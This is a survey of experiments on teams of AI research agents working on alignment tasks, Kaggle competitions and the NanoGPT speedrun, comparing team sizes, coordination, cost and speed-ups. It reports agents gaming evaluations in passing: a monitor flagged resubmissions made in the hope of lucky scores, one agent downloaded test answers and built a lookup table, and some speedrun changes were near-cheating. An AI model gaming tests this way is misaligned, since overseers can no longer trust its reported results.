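1. Run every training example through the untrained student and record the list of numbers with which the student represents it internally. Examples that the student treats as similar get similar numbers.
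2. Check whether a simple classifier, trained on the other examples, can predict the teacher's label from those numbers.
3. Check whether the example's nearest neighbours have the same label, and whether it has many close neighbours at all.
4. Favour examples on which the teacher was moderately confident. Very confident labels may reflect a shortcut, and very uncertain ones are mostly noise.
5. Combine these measures into one score, keep the best half of the examples, and train the student on those alone.

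The method presumably works because the student already groups similar answers together. If the teacher labels an answer "worse" but the student's internal numbers for it are close to those for answers labelled "better", the teacher has probably made a mistake.

An even simpler method trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). It scored 0.68. The human researchers had tuned four methods, including training on confident labels, and none scored above 0.23 on this task. The agents' version adds little more than a second phase, which a person could easily have thought of. This suggests that some of the agents' lead came from trying many variations that people hadn't got round to.

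### Assigned directions

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine copies a different short, vague starting direction to keep them from all pursuing similar ideas. They suggested that one agent use tools for examining the inside of a model and that another reweight the training data. Another direction, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) highlighted, was to combine the weak labels with techniques that need no labels.

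A second team of nine agents worked without directions. To compare the two teams, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few of these, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.7. The directed agents kept exploring different families, improved faster and finished at 0.97. The directions were only a few vague sentences written by people, but they apparently raised the final score by almost 0.3, which is more than the human baseline itself.

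But there was only one team of each kind, and teams of agents can differ a good deal by luck. Chen and colleagues later ran a similar test with seven teams per condition. The task was to make a model resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick it into helping with harmful requests. Some teams got no human idea, some got one idea shared by all five agents, and some got five different ideas, one per agent. All three groups did about equally well, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

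The five different ideas broadened the search at first. Chen and colleagues' measure of diversity can be converted to a number of equally used method families. By that count, teams with five ideas began with nearly four families, while teams that shared one idea began with just under three. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all the teams were using little more than one of the eight families.

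The April and August results may be compatible. In April the agents received hints and had to work out the details themselves. In August they received complete proposals, which they had to implement faithfully before trying anything else. Wen and colleagues had also found, in preliminary trials, that a pool of specific ideas written in advance by Claude worked much worse than vague directions. Perhaps a hint is more useful than a plan, but nobody has tested that with enough teams. For now, assigning directions is an easy precaution, but the evidence that it helps comes from a single comparison.

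How much convergence harms the research is also uncertain. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the August teams proposed relied on one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Yet Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely agents explored and how well they did. Human teams also concentrate on whatever seems to be working. The risk is that all the agents overlook a better family of methods.

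There is some evidence that this happens. For two of the failings, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with a judge model that rejected any proposal a researcher could easily have predicted. The more original methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the scored benchmarks. In a separate test of the trained models' behaviour, these methods did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

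Another possible remedy is to restart agents from their best work, as Cai and colleagues did. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, and also erased the record of earlier attempts. On a programming contest problem, a stalled team of four gained 9.2% this way, compared with 1.4% when it carried on without a restart. Restarts help agents that have become too cautious to make large changes, but they probably do less about shared blind spots.

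### Whether the methods work elsewhere

The nine agents had optimized their methods for one task, chat preferences. Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. They kept the methods fixed but allowed changes to their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, because it depended on the untrained student's guesses, which were much poorer for code.

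A test at production scale went less well. The researchers took a method that had scored 0.78 with smaller models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method uses the student's leaning towards one answer or the other to correct the teacher's labels, and on the production data those leanings were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the large model's preferences properly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. This was a single attempt with a method that wasn't the agents' best, so it doesn't establish that such methods fail at scale, but no agent-found method had yet been shown to work at that scale.

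The August study offers a likely reason for the uneven transfer. When Chen and colleagues had a team optimize its methods for a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model processes), its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two related, unseen tests, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. In the main experiment, each team had to improve on three to five tests at once. The winning methods then carried over to an unseen test for all ten failings, and they kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. For anyone running a modest number of agents, building several different tests before the agents start may help more than adding agents.

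Agents can also skip the small models and experiment directly on the large one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent's result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent was optimizing for the same audit that produced these figures, and the audit covers only ten failings. The work also required access to an unreleased frontier model and the computing power to train it repeatedly, which few small actors have.

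### From nine agents to thousands

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Their own experiment, which used 800 agent-hours, allows a rough check. Three hundred agents would use up that time in 2 hours and 40 minutes, barely enough for one fine-tuning run each. Three thousand would use it up in 16 minutes, before most of their first runs had finished.

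Each of the nine agents had about 89 hours, enough to do more than 40 runs in succession and learn from each one. A huge fleet would have to replace much of that learning by trying many approaches at once. If the best method needed ten rounds of revision at two hours each, no fleet could find it in less than 20 hours. That would still be six times faster than five days, and on problems with such short experiments, the claim that months of research could be compressed into hours isn't absurd. But a few hundred agents could get most of that gain too.

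The evidence on convergence fits the claim less well. Without assigned directions, nine agents converged on a few families of ideas, and people prevented this by writing nine directions. Someone would have to write thousands of directions for thousands of agents, and when Claude tried to generate a large pool of ideas in advance, the pool was again skewed towards self-training.

Larger teams also stop making progress in long runs. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents work for a week on all ten failings of a model with 72 billion parameters. The best valid result came on the third day. The agents then made 112 more submissions over another 80 hours without improving on it. Those 960 agent-hours were more work than the whole April experiment. Some submissions scored higher, but the researchers rejected them because the models had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

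Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from coming up with ideas to designing tests that agents can optimize for without overfitting. Adding agents makes such tests harder to design, because each extra submission is another chance to score well by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the test. The monitoring system in the August study flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance.

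## Experiments that vary the number of agents

Wen and colleagues ran nine agents on their alignment problem but did not test smaller or larger teams, so their experiment doesn't show how much the last few agents added. In 2026, several other groups varied the number of agents or how they worked together, while keeping the task and the model the same. The largest of their teams had fourteen agents.

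### One, four and eight agents

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested up to eight agents on 30 old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given data set. Each agent had its own graphics processor (GPU). The score was the percentile rank the agents' entry would have earned on the competition's leaderboard, where 0 is last place and 100 is first.

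A coordinating program stored every solution and its score. Whenever an agent became free, the program gave it a solution to improve, usually one of the best so far. In 15% of cases, it gave the agent two solutions to combine instead. The agent could explore the data, run small trials and fix its own bugs before submitting. The program then graded the submission on examples whose answers the agents never saw. No agent had to wait for the others, so eight GPUs got through about eight times as many experiments as one.

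| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight agents, nothing shared | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight agents grading their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Eight agents, newer model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Going from one agent to four added 14 points after a day. Going from four to eight added 0.6, and after three days the eight agents were half a point behind the four. With standard errors of about 3.5 points, the experiment is too imprecise to show whether the last four agents helped a little or not at all.

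Eight agents were clearly faster than one. They scored 59.9 after three hours, while a single agent needed 24 hours to reach 56.8. Both used 24 GPU-hours, so the eight agents did at least as well with the same compute in an eighth of the time. Their lead at 24 GPU-hours was within the noise, but it grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours.

These are comparisons with one agent. The leaderboards show how well people did but not how long they worked, so the experiment can't measure a speed-up over a human team. Winning Kaggle solutions are often public and may have been in the model's training data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that a longer search may simply give the agents more chances to recall one of them.

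### Why eight separate agents ended level with one

Eight agents that shared nothing led the single agent by 13 points after three hours and by 7 after a day. By the third day, the lead was down to 1.7 points, well within the noise.

In this version, every agent started each solution from scratch, and the program kept the best one. Extra attempts like these soon add little. The single agent made far fewer attempts, but it could build on solutions that already worked, so it kept improving and caught up. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that unless agents share their work, seven of the eight GPUs only produce the same result sooner.

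However, the agents in this test couldn't see each other's solutions and also forgot their own after each submission. Eight agents that each kept refining a separate line of work might have done better.

In a competition on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, a shared record of earlier attempts helped agents improve their entry. One attempt added a second training task, and the score fell. The next agent read the logs, noticed that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, and trained a larger model for longer, which earned a bronze medal. The next step reused a data preparation method from a much weaker solution, and the entry eventually reached gold. A program that kept only the best of many fresh attempts would have discarded both the failed change and the weak solution.

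How much agents gain from sharing work depends on how accurately that work is scored. When the eight agents graded their own work, they did no better after a day than one agent with proper grading, and they made no progress over the next two days. In one case, an agent mixed up two ways of writing the answer labels, and the grading function gave every prediction a perfect score. A search that favours the best-scoring solution so far will keep returning to one with a bug like that.

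Hidden grading also misses some improper methods. On a second set of 20 research tasks, the eight agents beat the best published result on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code and found that only six of these results came from clean methods. In one of the other five, an agent had downloaded the test answers and built a lookup table from them.

### Extending the curve to 300 agents

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight agents:

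P = 100 · g/(g+1)

g = α · log(γt+1) · log(βN+1)

P is the percentile rank, N is the number of agents and t is the time in hours. The fitted values are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. With base-10 logarithms, the formula matches the measured scores to within a little over two points. For eight agents after 24 hours, the two logarithms are 1.81 and 1.60, so g is about 2.8 and P is about 74.

The same formula can be turned around to ask how long a team needs to reach a given score.

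| Agents | Score after 24 hours | Time to reach a score of 74 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57 | 93 days |
| 8 | 74 | 24 hours |
| 20 | 78 | 10 hours |
| 50 | 81 | 6 hours |
| 300 | 85 | 2.7 hours |
| 200,000 | 91 | 47 minutes |

Meta tested no more than eight agents and ran them for no longer than a few days. The table's figures for 20 or more agents are extrapolations, and so is the 93-day figure.

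Taken at face value, the formula implies that 300 agents are about 3.8 times as fast as 20 and about twice as fast as 50. In the growth models, a parallelization penalty of λ = 0.5 gives nearly the same gains. Going from 300 agents to 200,000 multiplies the speed by only another 3.5, which corresponds to λ of about 0.2. The large developer's lead on this target is therefore about two hours. On a harder target of 91, 300 agents would need about six weeks to reach what 200,000 agents reach in a day.

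In these figures, each added agent comes with its own GPU, so labour and experiment compute grow together. An actor that runs 300 agents on 20 GPUs should expect a smaller speedup.

The lower rows are also hard to trust because the formula leaves out serial steps. Meta allowed a single program to run for up to nine hours, far longer than the 47 minutes in the last row.

The formula also assumes that enough agents would eventually take first place in every competition, which the results for individual competitions make doubtful. In six of the 30, eight agents finished below the 40th percentile, and their score changed by less than five points between the third hour and the third day. If the scores in those six stayed the same and the agents came first in all the others, the average would be 84. The scores of 85 and 91 therefore require progress in competitions where eight agents made almost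 none. Every copy may have the same weakness on these problems.

The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed budget of C GPU-hours between agents and time. Agents and hours enter it in the same way, so the product of the logarithms is largest when βN equals γt, which gives N = √(γC/β). Three hundred agents running for a day use 7,200 GPU-hours. According to the formula, the best use of that budget is 62 agents running for almost five days, but the gain is only about one point, so an actor in a hurry loses very little by running all 300 at once.

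Upgrading the model helped far more than doubling the number of agents. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score of eight agents after a day rose from 71.8 to 81.5. By the formula, the older model would have needed about 66 agents to reach the same score.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspect that β depends on how the team is organised and not on the model. To test this, they kept β unchanged, refitted the formula's other two values to results from one and two agents using the newer model, and predicted the scores for eight agents. The typical error was 3.6 points, which is fairly good, but the formula's early predictions were far off. It predicted 62 after three hours, when the agents scored 71.7.

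### Four agents for the price of one

Meta's larger teams had more hardware per hour than its smaller ones. Tan and colleagues, who found that restarts helped a stalled team, also compared one agent with four at equal total cost. The four agents split the budget and did not see one another's work. Each version ran three times on each task.

On average, four agents scored 21% higher than one on the programming contest and 10% higher on another optimization problem. Their program for a simulated processor also needed 14% fewer steps than one agent's. On nanochat, where the task is to get a better small language model from five minutes of training, four agents did no better than one.

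Much of the 21% gain came from avoiding bad runs. The single agent's best run scored 961,000 points, almost exactly the average for four agents, but its other runs were much worse and brought its average down to 795,000. Taking the best of four agents removes most of this bad luck. It raises the best achievable score less, by only 5%.

The four agents improved their contest score by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Letting agents see each other's solutions had mixed effects. Before its first restart, a team that shared solutions was 13% ahead of the separate agents on the optimization problem but slightly behind them on the contest.

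Tan and colleagues attribute the stalling to the agents' growing histories. Over the first part of a run, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30, and the agents reasoned a quarter as much before each edit. A team that shared solutions and restarted three times with empty memories finished 39% above the single agent on the contest, again at the same cost. For a small actor, clearing the agents' memories is therefore a cheaper improvement than renting more agents.

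### When fourteen agents do worse than two

In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) of Harvard tested teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some agents in each team proposed experiments and the others carried them out. All the agents could read a shared log of results, a list of dead ends and a forum for criticising proposals.

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
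| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting which molecules block hERG, a channel in heart cells (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Predicting how well variants of a coronavirus protein bind to human cells (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The largest team wasn't the best on any of the three tasks. Each entry is a single run, so small differences mean little. When Gao and colleagues repeated the nine-agent run on hERG, the scores ranged from 0.830 to 0.867, and the 14-agent score falls inside that range. On the coronavirus protein, three runs with nine agents scored between 0.635 and 0.685. The drop from 0.874 with two agents to 0.506 with fourteen is much too large for that variation between runs to explain.

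One possible reason is that a larger team has fewer chances to learn from earlier results. On the language-model task, two agents needed about 26 rounds to run 51 experiments, while fourteen agents needed about four rounds to run 50. Most of the fourteen agents' experiments therefore started before the others' results were available. Nine agents may have balanced speed and learning better, since they matched the two agents' score in about eight rounds. That would be a speed-up of about three if all the agents had worked at the same time, but this is a projection, because Gao and colleagues had to run them in turn.

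Gao and colleagues measured how the speed of experiments changes when the team stays the same and the number of GPUs increases. An experiment took 9.7 minutes on average with one GPU, 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four, so four GPUs made the work 2.2 times as fast. The agents' thinking time didn't shrink. By Amdahl's formula, both results fit if about 30% of the work can't be done in parallel, which would limit the speed-up to a little over three times however many GPUs the team had. They think better scheduling could remove some of the delay, for example by giving each free GPU the next experiment immediately.

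Their advice on team size is to run just enough agents to keep the available chips busy, then use a small pilot to choose how many agents propose experiments. If agents repeat one another's proposals or rediscover dead ends, the team is too large. On this advice, someone with 20 GPUs and five-minute experiments has little use for 300 agents on one project.

### Sharing helps unevenly

Gao and colleagues also compared their nine-agent team with nine agents that couldn't see each other's work. On a task about which cells signal to each other, isolation cut the score from 0.924 to 0.435. On hERG, it made hardly any difference (0.853 against 0.867).

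Agents that could read the common records but not comment on each other's ideas did worse than fully isolated agents on two of the four tasks. On one of these, predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins in blood, they scored 0.714, against 0.784 for the isolated agents and 0.873 for the full team. These were also single runs, but they suggest that reading other agents' results without discussing them can be worse than working alone.

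*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song et al., 2026) found something similar with four agents that wrote kernels, small programs that run on a GPU. The agents worked separately, shared their findings, or shared findings while each had a specialised role. The study tried four kernels with each of two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Astra, and seven of the eight combinations produced working programs.

Sharing alone made the final program faster in five cases and slower in two, both with Luna, the weaker model. The larger slowdown was 31%. Sharing with specialised roles produced the fastest program in all seven cases, taking 2% to 28% less time than the programs from separate agents. The study did not test roles without sharing, so the roles may account for most of the improvement. Assigned directions seemed to help Wen and colleagues' nine agents in much the same way, by making them slower to converge on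 the same ideas.

The choice of model again mattered more than how the agents were organised. With four separate agents, switching from Luna to Astra cut the running time by 35% to 73% on the three kernels that both models completed. Only Astra completed the fourth kernel, and it did so however the agents were organised.

Whether coordination is worthwhile depends on how the task is structured and how much overhead the coordination adds. Zhou and colleagues cite *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), for this point.

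### Speed or harder problems

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam uses results of this kind to argue against high hopes for agent swarms. Naam grants that more agents solve many problems faster, but says they add much less to intelligence, which Naam defines as the ability to solve harder problems. These gains in intelligence often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Unless agents become much better at dividing up problems, Naam finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones.

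Naam compares measured gains from adding agents with the gains that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume. The chart scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. At a billion agents, the forecast gains are orders of magnitude larger than those extrapolated from the measurements.

The Meta formula and a growth model with λ = 0.5 can predict very different gains from adding agents. After 24 hours, the Meta formula gives a gain of 1.4 units for 100 agents and 2.1 units for a billion. In the growth model, research output gains 4.2 units with 100 agents and about 14,600 with a billion.

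But part of that gap comes from comparing different quantities. A percentile rank can't exceed 100, so its curve must flatten, whereas research output has no upper limit. Growth models describe the pace of research, and the closest match in Meta's data is the time needed to reach a fixed score. By that measure, the formula agrees with λ = 0.5 between 20 and 300 agents and falls well below it above 300. Naam's scepticism therefore applies better to fleets of 200,000 or a billion agents than to a modest one.

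A large enough difference in speed is also hard to distinguish from a difference in intelligence. By the formula, a single agent would need more than a thousand years to reach the score that 300 agents reach in a day. If that were true, the 300 agents would in practice have solved a harder problem. The stronger evidence for Naam's view is the six competitions where eight agents made almost no progress in three days, and where more time and more experiments changed very little.

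The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on the blog *Noahpinion*, wasn't sure how much the argument matters while models keep improving steadily. The results from Meta and from Zhou and colleagues support his doubt, since a better model helped more than better teamwork in both. But an actor that has 300 copies of one model and no access to a better one can't get that larger benefit.

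Others expect agents to get better at teamwork. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) abandons an earlier belief that people would need to design organisations for agents much as they design companies, and now regards organising work as another thing AI can learn. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that agents trained as teams would replace teams held together by elaborate prompts. The experiments described here all used ordinary models in structures that people had largely designed, so they can't rule out such improvements. Naam also accepts that the diminishing returns may change and that the experimental data is limited.

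The teams were also far smaller than the few hundred agents in dispute, and most ran on models that were no longer the best by the time Naam wrote. Only Zhou and colleagues used GPT-6-Astra, in a team of four. Sharing alone improved Astra's results on all four kernels but worsened Luna's on two of the three it could complete. Perhaps stronger models are better at choosing which of the other agents' findings to use, but seven comparisons, each run only once, are too few to tell.

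## Small fleets improving how language models are trained

Most of those experiments compared agents only with other agents. Comparing agents with people requires a problem that people have worked on for years, with some record of how much effort each gain took. The NanoGPT speedrun nearly meets these requirements. Its subject, training a small language model faster, also resembles the AI research that a small organization might do with its own agents.

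### The speedrun and its records

The speedrun is a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text in the shortest time. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and 3.28 is about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Contestants may change almost everything about the training. Each record holder publishes the code, and the next contestant starts from it.

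By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the records by how hard each idea was to think of. The last column below gives the cut in training time. Most of the figures come from the list of records in Brunborg (2026), *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

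| Depth | Meaning | Example | Cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer | 21% |
| Deep | A novel idea, or an unexpected one from another field | Storing extra information about pairs of neighbouring words | 5.3% |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases | 2.0% |
| Shallow | A library update or a changed setting | Halving a cap on the model's raw outputs | 4.8% |

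Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its weights. It evens out each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate. The developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it, which is some evidence that work on a tiny model can be useful for larger ones.

The depth of an idea doesn't determine the size of its gain, as the 4.8% for a changed setting shows. Shallow and moderate records account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speed-up, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ideas. But contestants made many of the early gains by importing techniques other researchers had already published. After January 2025, a third of the records relied on ideas invented in the speedrun itself.

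Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. These four records cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%, and METR rated all of them shallow or moderate. This is weak evidence against agents, because recent human records were similar. One of the four agent systems also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

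In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. A single agent gets a training program of about 630 lines and a page of instructions. It edits the program, trains a small model for about five minutes, and checks the loss. It keeps the edit if the loss has improved. Otherwise it undoes the edit and tries something else.

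Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* reproduces an early chart showing 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. Most of these changes adjusted known settings, such as halving the batch size or lowering the learning rate over a longer stretch at the end of training. Karpathy then let the agent run for about two days. Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made training a larger model 11% faster. At five minutes each, 700 runs would take 58 hours on one chip, so the figures must be rounded, or some runs overlapped or stopped early.

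gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) recounts that Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand and missed these improvements. He said the gains were real but the work wasn't groundbreaking research. Some critics told him he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically tuning models. He replied that those methods were far weaker because, unlike a language model, they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments.

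Nobody timed a person on the same job, but later estimates from the speedrun give a rough idea of how long it would take. A 1% gain there takes about 2 hours of work with a borrowed technique and about 16 with an original one. At those rates, an 11% gain would take one person between 22 and 176 hours, or three days to a month. The lower figure is probably closer, since the agent mostly changed known settings. Even if the job took 176 hours, ten people who divided it perfectly would have finished in about two working days, no later than the agent.

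Around the same time, Karpathy also tried eight agents at once. In one arrangement they worked independently, and in another a chief scientist gave tasks to junior researchers. According to *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, running the experiments side by side was easy and the agents implemented ideas well, but the ideas were bad. The agents lacked scientific judgement in both arrangements.

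Karpathy still expects swarms to work. He wants autoresearch to grow from the equivalent of one PhD student into that of a research community, and thinks a swarm could improve any measure that can be evaluated efficiently. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the system overnight on a company model and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments. His gain was larger than Karpathy's and took a twentieth as many experiments, perhaps because his model had more room for improvement.

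### What another 1% costs

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to compare what agents and people achieve with the same budget. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The figures for human effort are based on interviews with two prolific contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or 14 hours per percentage point. A language model's estimates for all the records, corrected against the interviews, came to 16 hours per percentage point. At $150 an hour, each further 1% costs about $2,500.

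Suppose an agent's gains rise quickly and then flatten, as in this invented example.

| Spent on the agent | Agent's gain | Cost of the same gain from people | Money saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | 0.5% | $1,250 | $750 |
| $1,000 | 0.9% | $2,250 | $1,250 |
| $2,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $3,250 | 1.3% | $3,250 | nothing |
| $10,000 | 1.4% | $3,500 | a loss of $6,500 |

The expenditure horizon is $3,250, where the two cost curves cross. But it is best to stop the agent after about $1,000, because the next $1,000 yields 0.3% if spent on the agent and 0.4% if spent on people.

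For the real test, METR started six models from record 78 and gave each 32 H100 chips, five days and up to $10,000. The budget covered inference and experiment compute, and most of it went to experiments. When the researchers re-ran the solutions from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 many times, they found that the apparent gains were noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster.

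These horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. Dividing each horizon by that price gives the gain at which the curves cross.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Gain there | GPT-5.5: horizon | Gain there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

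The true price per record is probably above $2,500, because METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking about the speedrun and chatting with others. Spread over that person's 18 records, that time adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the records covered in the interviews took on average. A higher price makes the agents look like better value, but it hardly changes how much they achieved, because both models had made nearly all their progress within the first few thousand dollars.

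The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' ideas and judged about 70% good enough to merge. The favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of feeding data to the chips, which the agent found by studying its own timing logs. Most of the other ideas only adjusted settings, or "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings. Some changes were close to cheating, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was almost at the target.

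### Low and high branches

METR explains the flattening with an apple-picking model, in which improvements are apples hanging at different heights. Agents pick the low ones cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people can reach both at a higher cost. An agent therefore beats a person on a small budget and loses on a large one. Running the agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already picked the low apples. A new AI model that can reach higher brings another burst of progress, which also runs out.

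The usual comparison between agents' patches of about 1% and Muon's 21% is a little unfair to the agents. Muon was the third record, when training still took half an hour and large gains were easier to find. Since January 2025, the typical record has cut the time by only about 1%, whoever set it.

A better comparison is a record from January 2026 called Paired Head Attention, a new way for the model to look back over earlier text. Its inventor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and this was the one that worked. It cut training time by 3.1%, twice as much as Opus 4.8 did in five days with 32 chips. One of the two contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both spent most of their time on ideas that failed and often worked on a single chip.

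A new human idea comes with settings that nobody has tuned, which gives agents more easy improvements to find. An actor with agents and a few good researchers can alternate between having the researchers propose ideas and having the agents tune them, so the agents stay useful. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that METR didn't measure people and agents working together. METR also didn't test Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5, the newest models at the time.

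### Deeper improvements since the summer

Prime Intellect tested those newer models in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. The company ran 18 models on another track of the speedrun, where contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. The agents started from a score of 3,290 steps, had no internet access, and didn't see the human record of 2,600.

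Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, which closed 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 only 8%, though GPT-5.5's best run lasted little more than a day. Better models got better results, but none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found the same winning ideas. The best models experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together.

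So careful work with familiar ideas can recover most of what people achieved on this track. The models may have had some help from papers in their training data. METR had found such contamination in trial runs that started from an older speedrun record, where agents recalled later improvements by name.

On the main track, the AI company Recursive used an automated system to cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. This 2.8% reduction is more than twice as large as the reduction from any of the four earlier records credited to agents.

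One entry then cut the record from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds by combining a new optimizer, a huge table of word sequences and several other changes. Brunborg's list doesn't include who set that record, so it can't be used as evidence for either side. In October 2026, Brunborg cut the time to 6.7 seconds, a bigger proportional gain than all the records since January 2025 combined.

Brunborg's method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence in a large collection of text. During training, the model receives the most likely next words as hints and learns how much weight to give them. It no longer has to memorize rare passages, such as a line from *The Merchant of Venice* that appears a handful of times in billions of words. On such passages, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, though most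 of the overall gain came from everyday phrases.

This is a deep improvement, and Brunborg presents it as a person's work, though that doesn't rule out AI help with the code. It may matter less for large models, which memorize more on their own. It also doesn't fit the human cost curve. At $2,500 for each 1%, a sixfold speed-up should cost about $445,000, well above the $250,000 that METR estimated for all the human work on the speedrun up to April 2026. The expenditure horizon compares agents with people at steady tuning, and METR warns that it works poorly when progress comes in jumps, so it is of little use to an actor who cares mainly about the jumps.

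### Whether more agents would help

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes the largest search on the speedrun with a detailed public account. Two agents, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the optimizer track for two weeks and could start dozens of helper agents. They ran about 10,000 experiments and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

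The agents needed human ideas to reach this result. The winning recipe was based on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had just posted online. The Claude agent found it only because the staff had restarted the agent after it stopped working. When the staff required every idea to be new in one round, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also stepped in about 100 times, often just to check on progress. By August, human contestants had progressed to 2,600 steps.

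The 2% lead was expensive. Even at $2 per chip-hour, the hardware would have cost $28,000. At METR's rate for the main track, people would have charged about $5,000 for the same lead.

The August runs allow a rough estimate of how much adding agents would help if they worked separately. After a day, two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart, which implies a standard deviation of about 48 if the results follow a bell curve. Fable 5's best run, probably the best of three, had reached 3,010 steps by then. The best of 300 separate runs would be about 100 steps lower, at roughly 2,910. That single run reached 2,726 by continuing for another week, with about a thirty-fifth of the computing power of 300 one-day runs. Agents that shared their findings might do better than separate runs, although four agents did no better than one on Karpathy's nanochat code when Tan and colleagues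 held the total cost equal.

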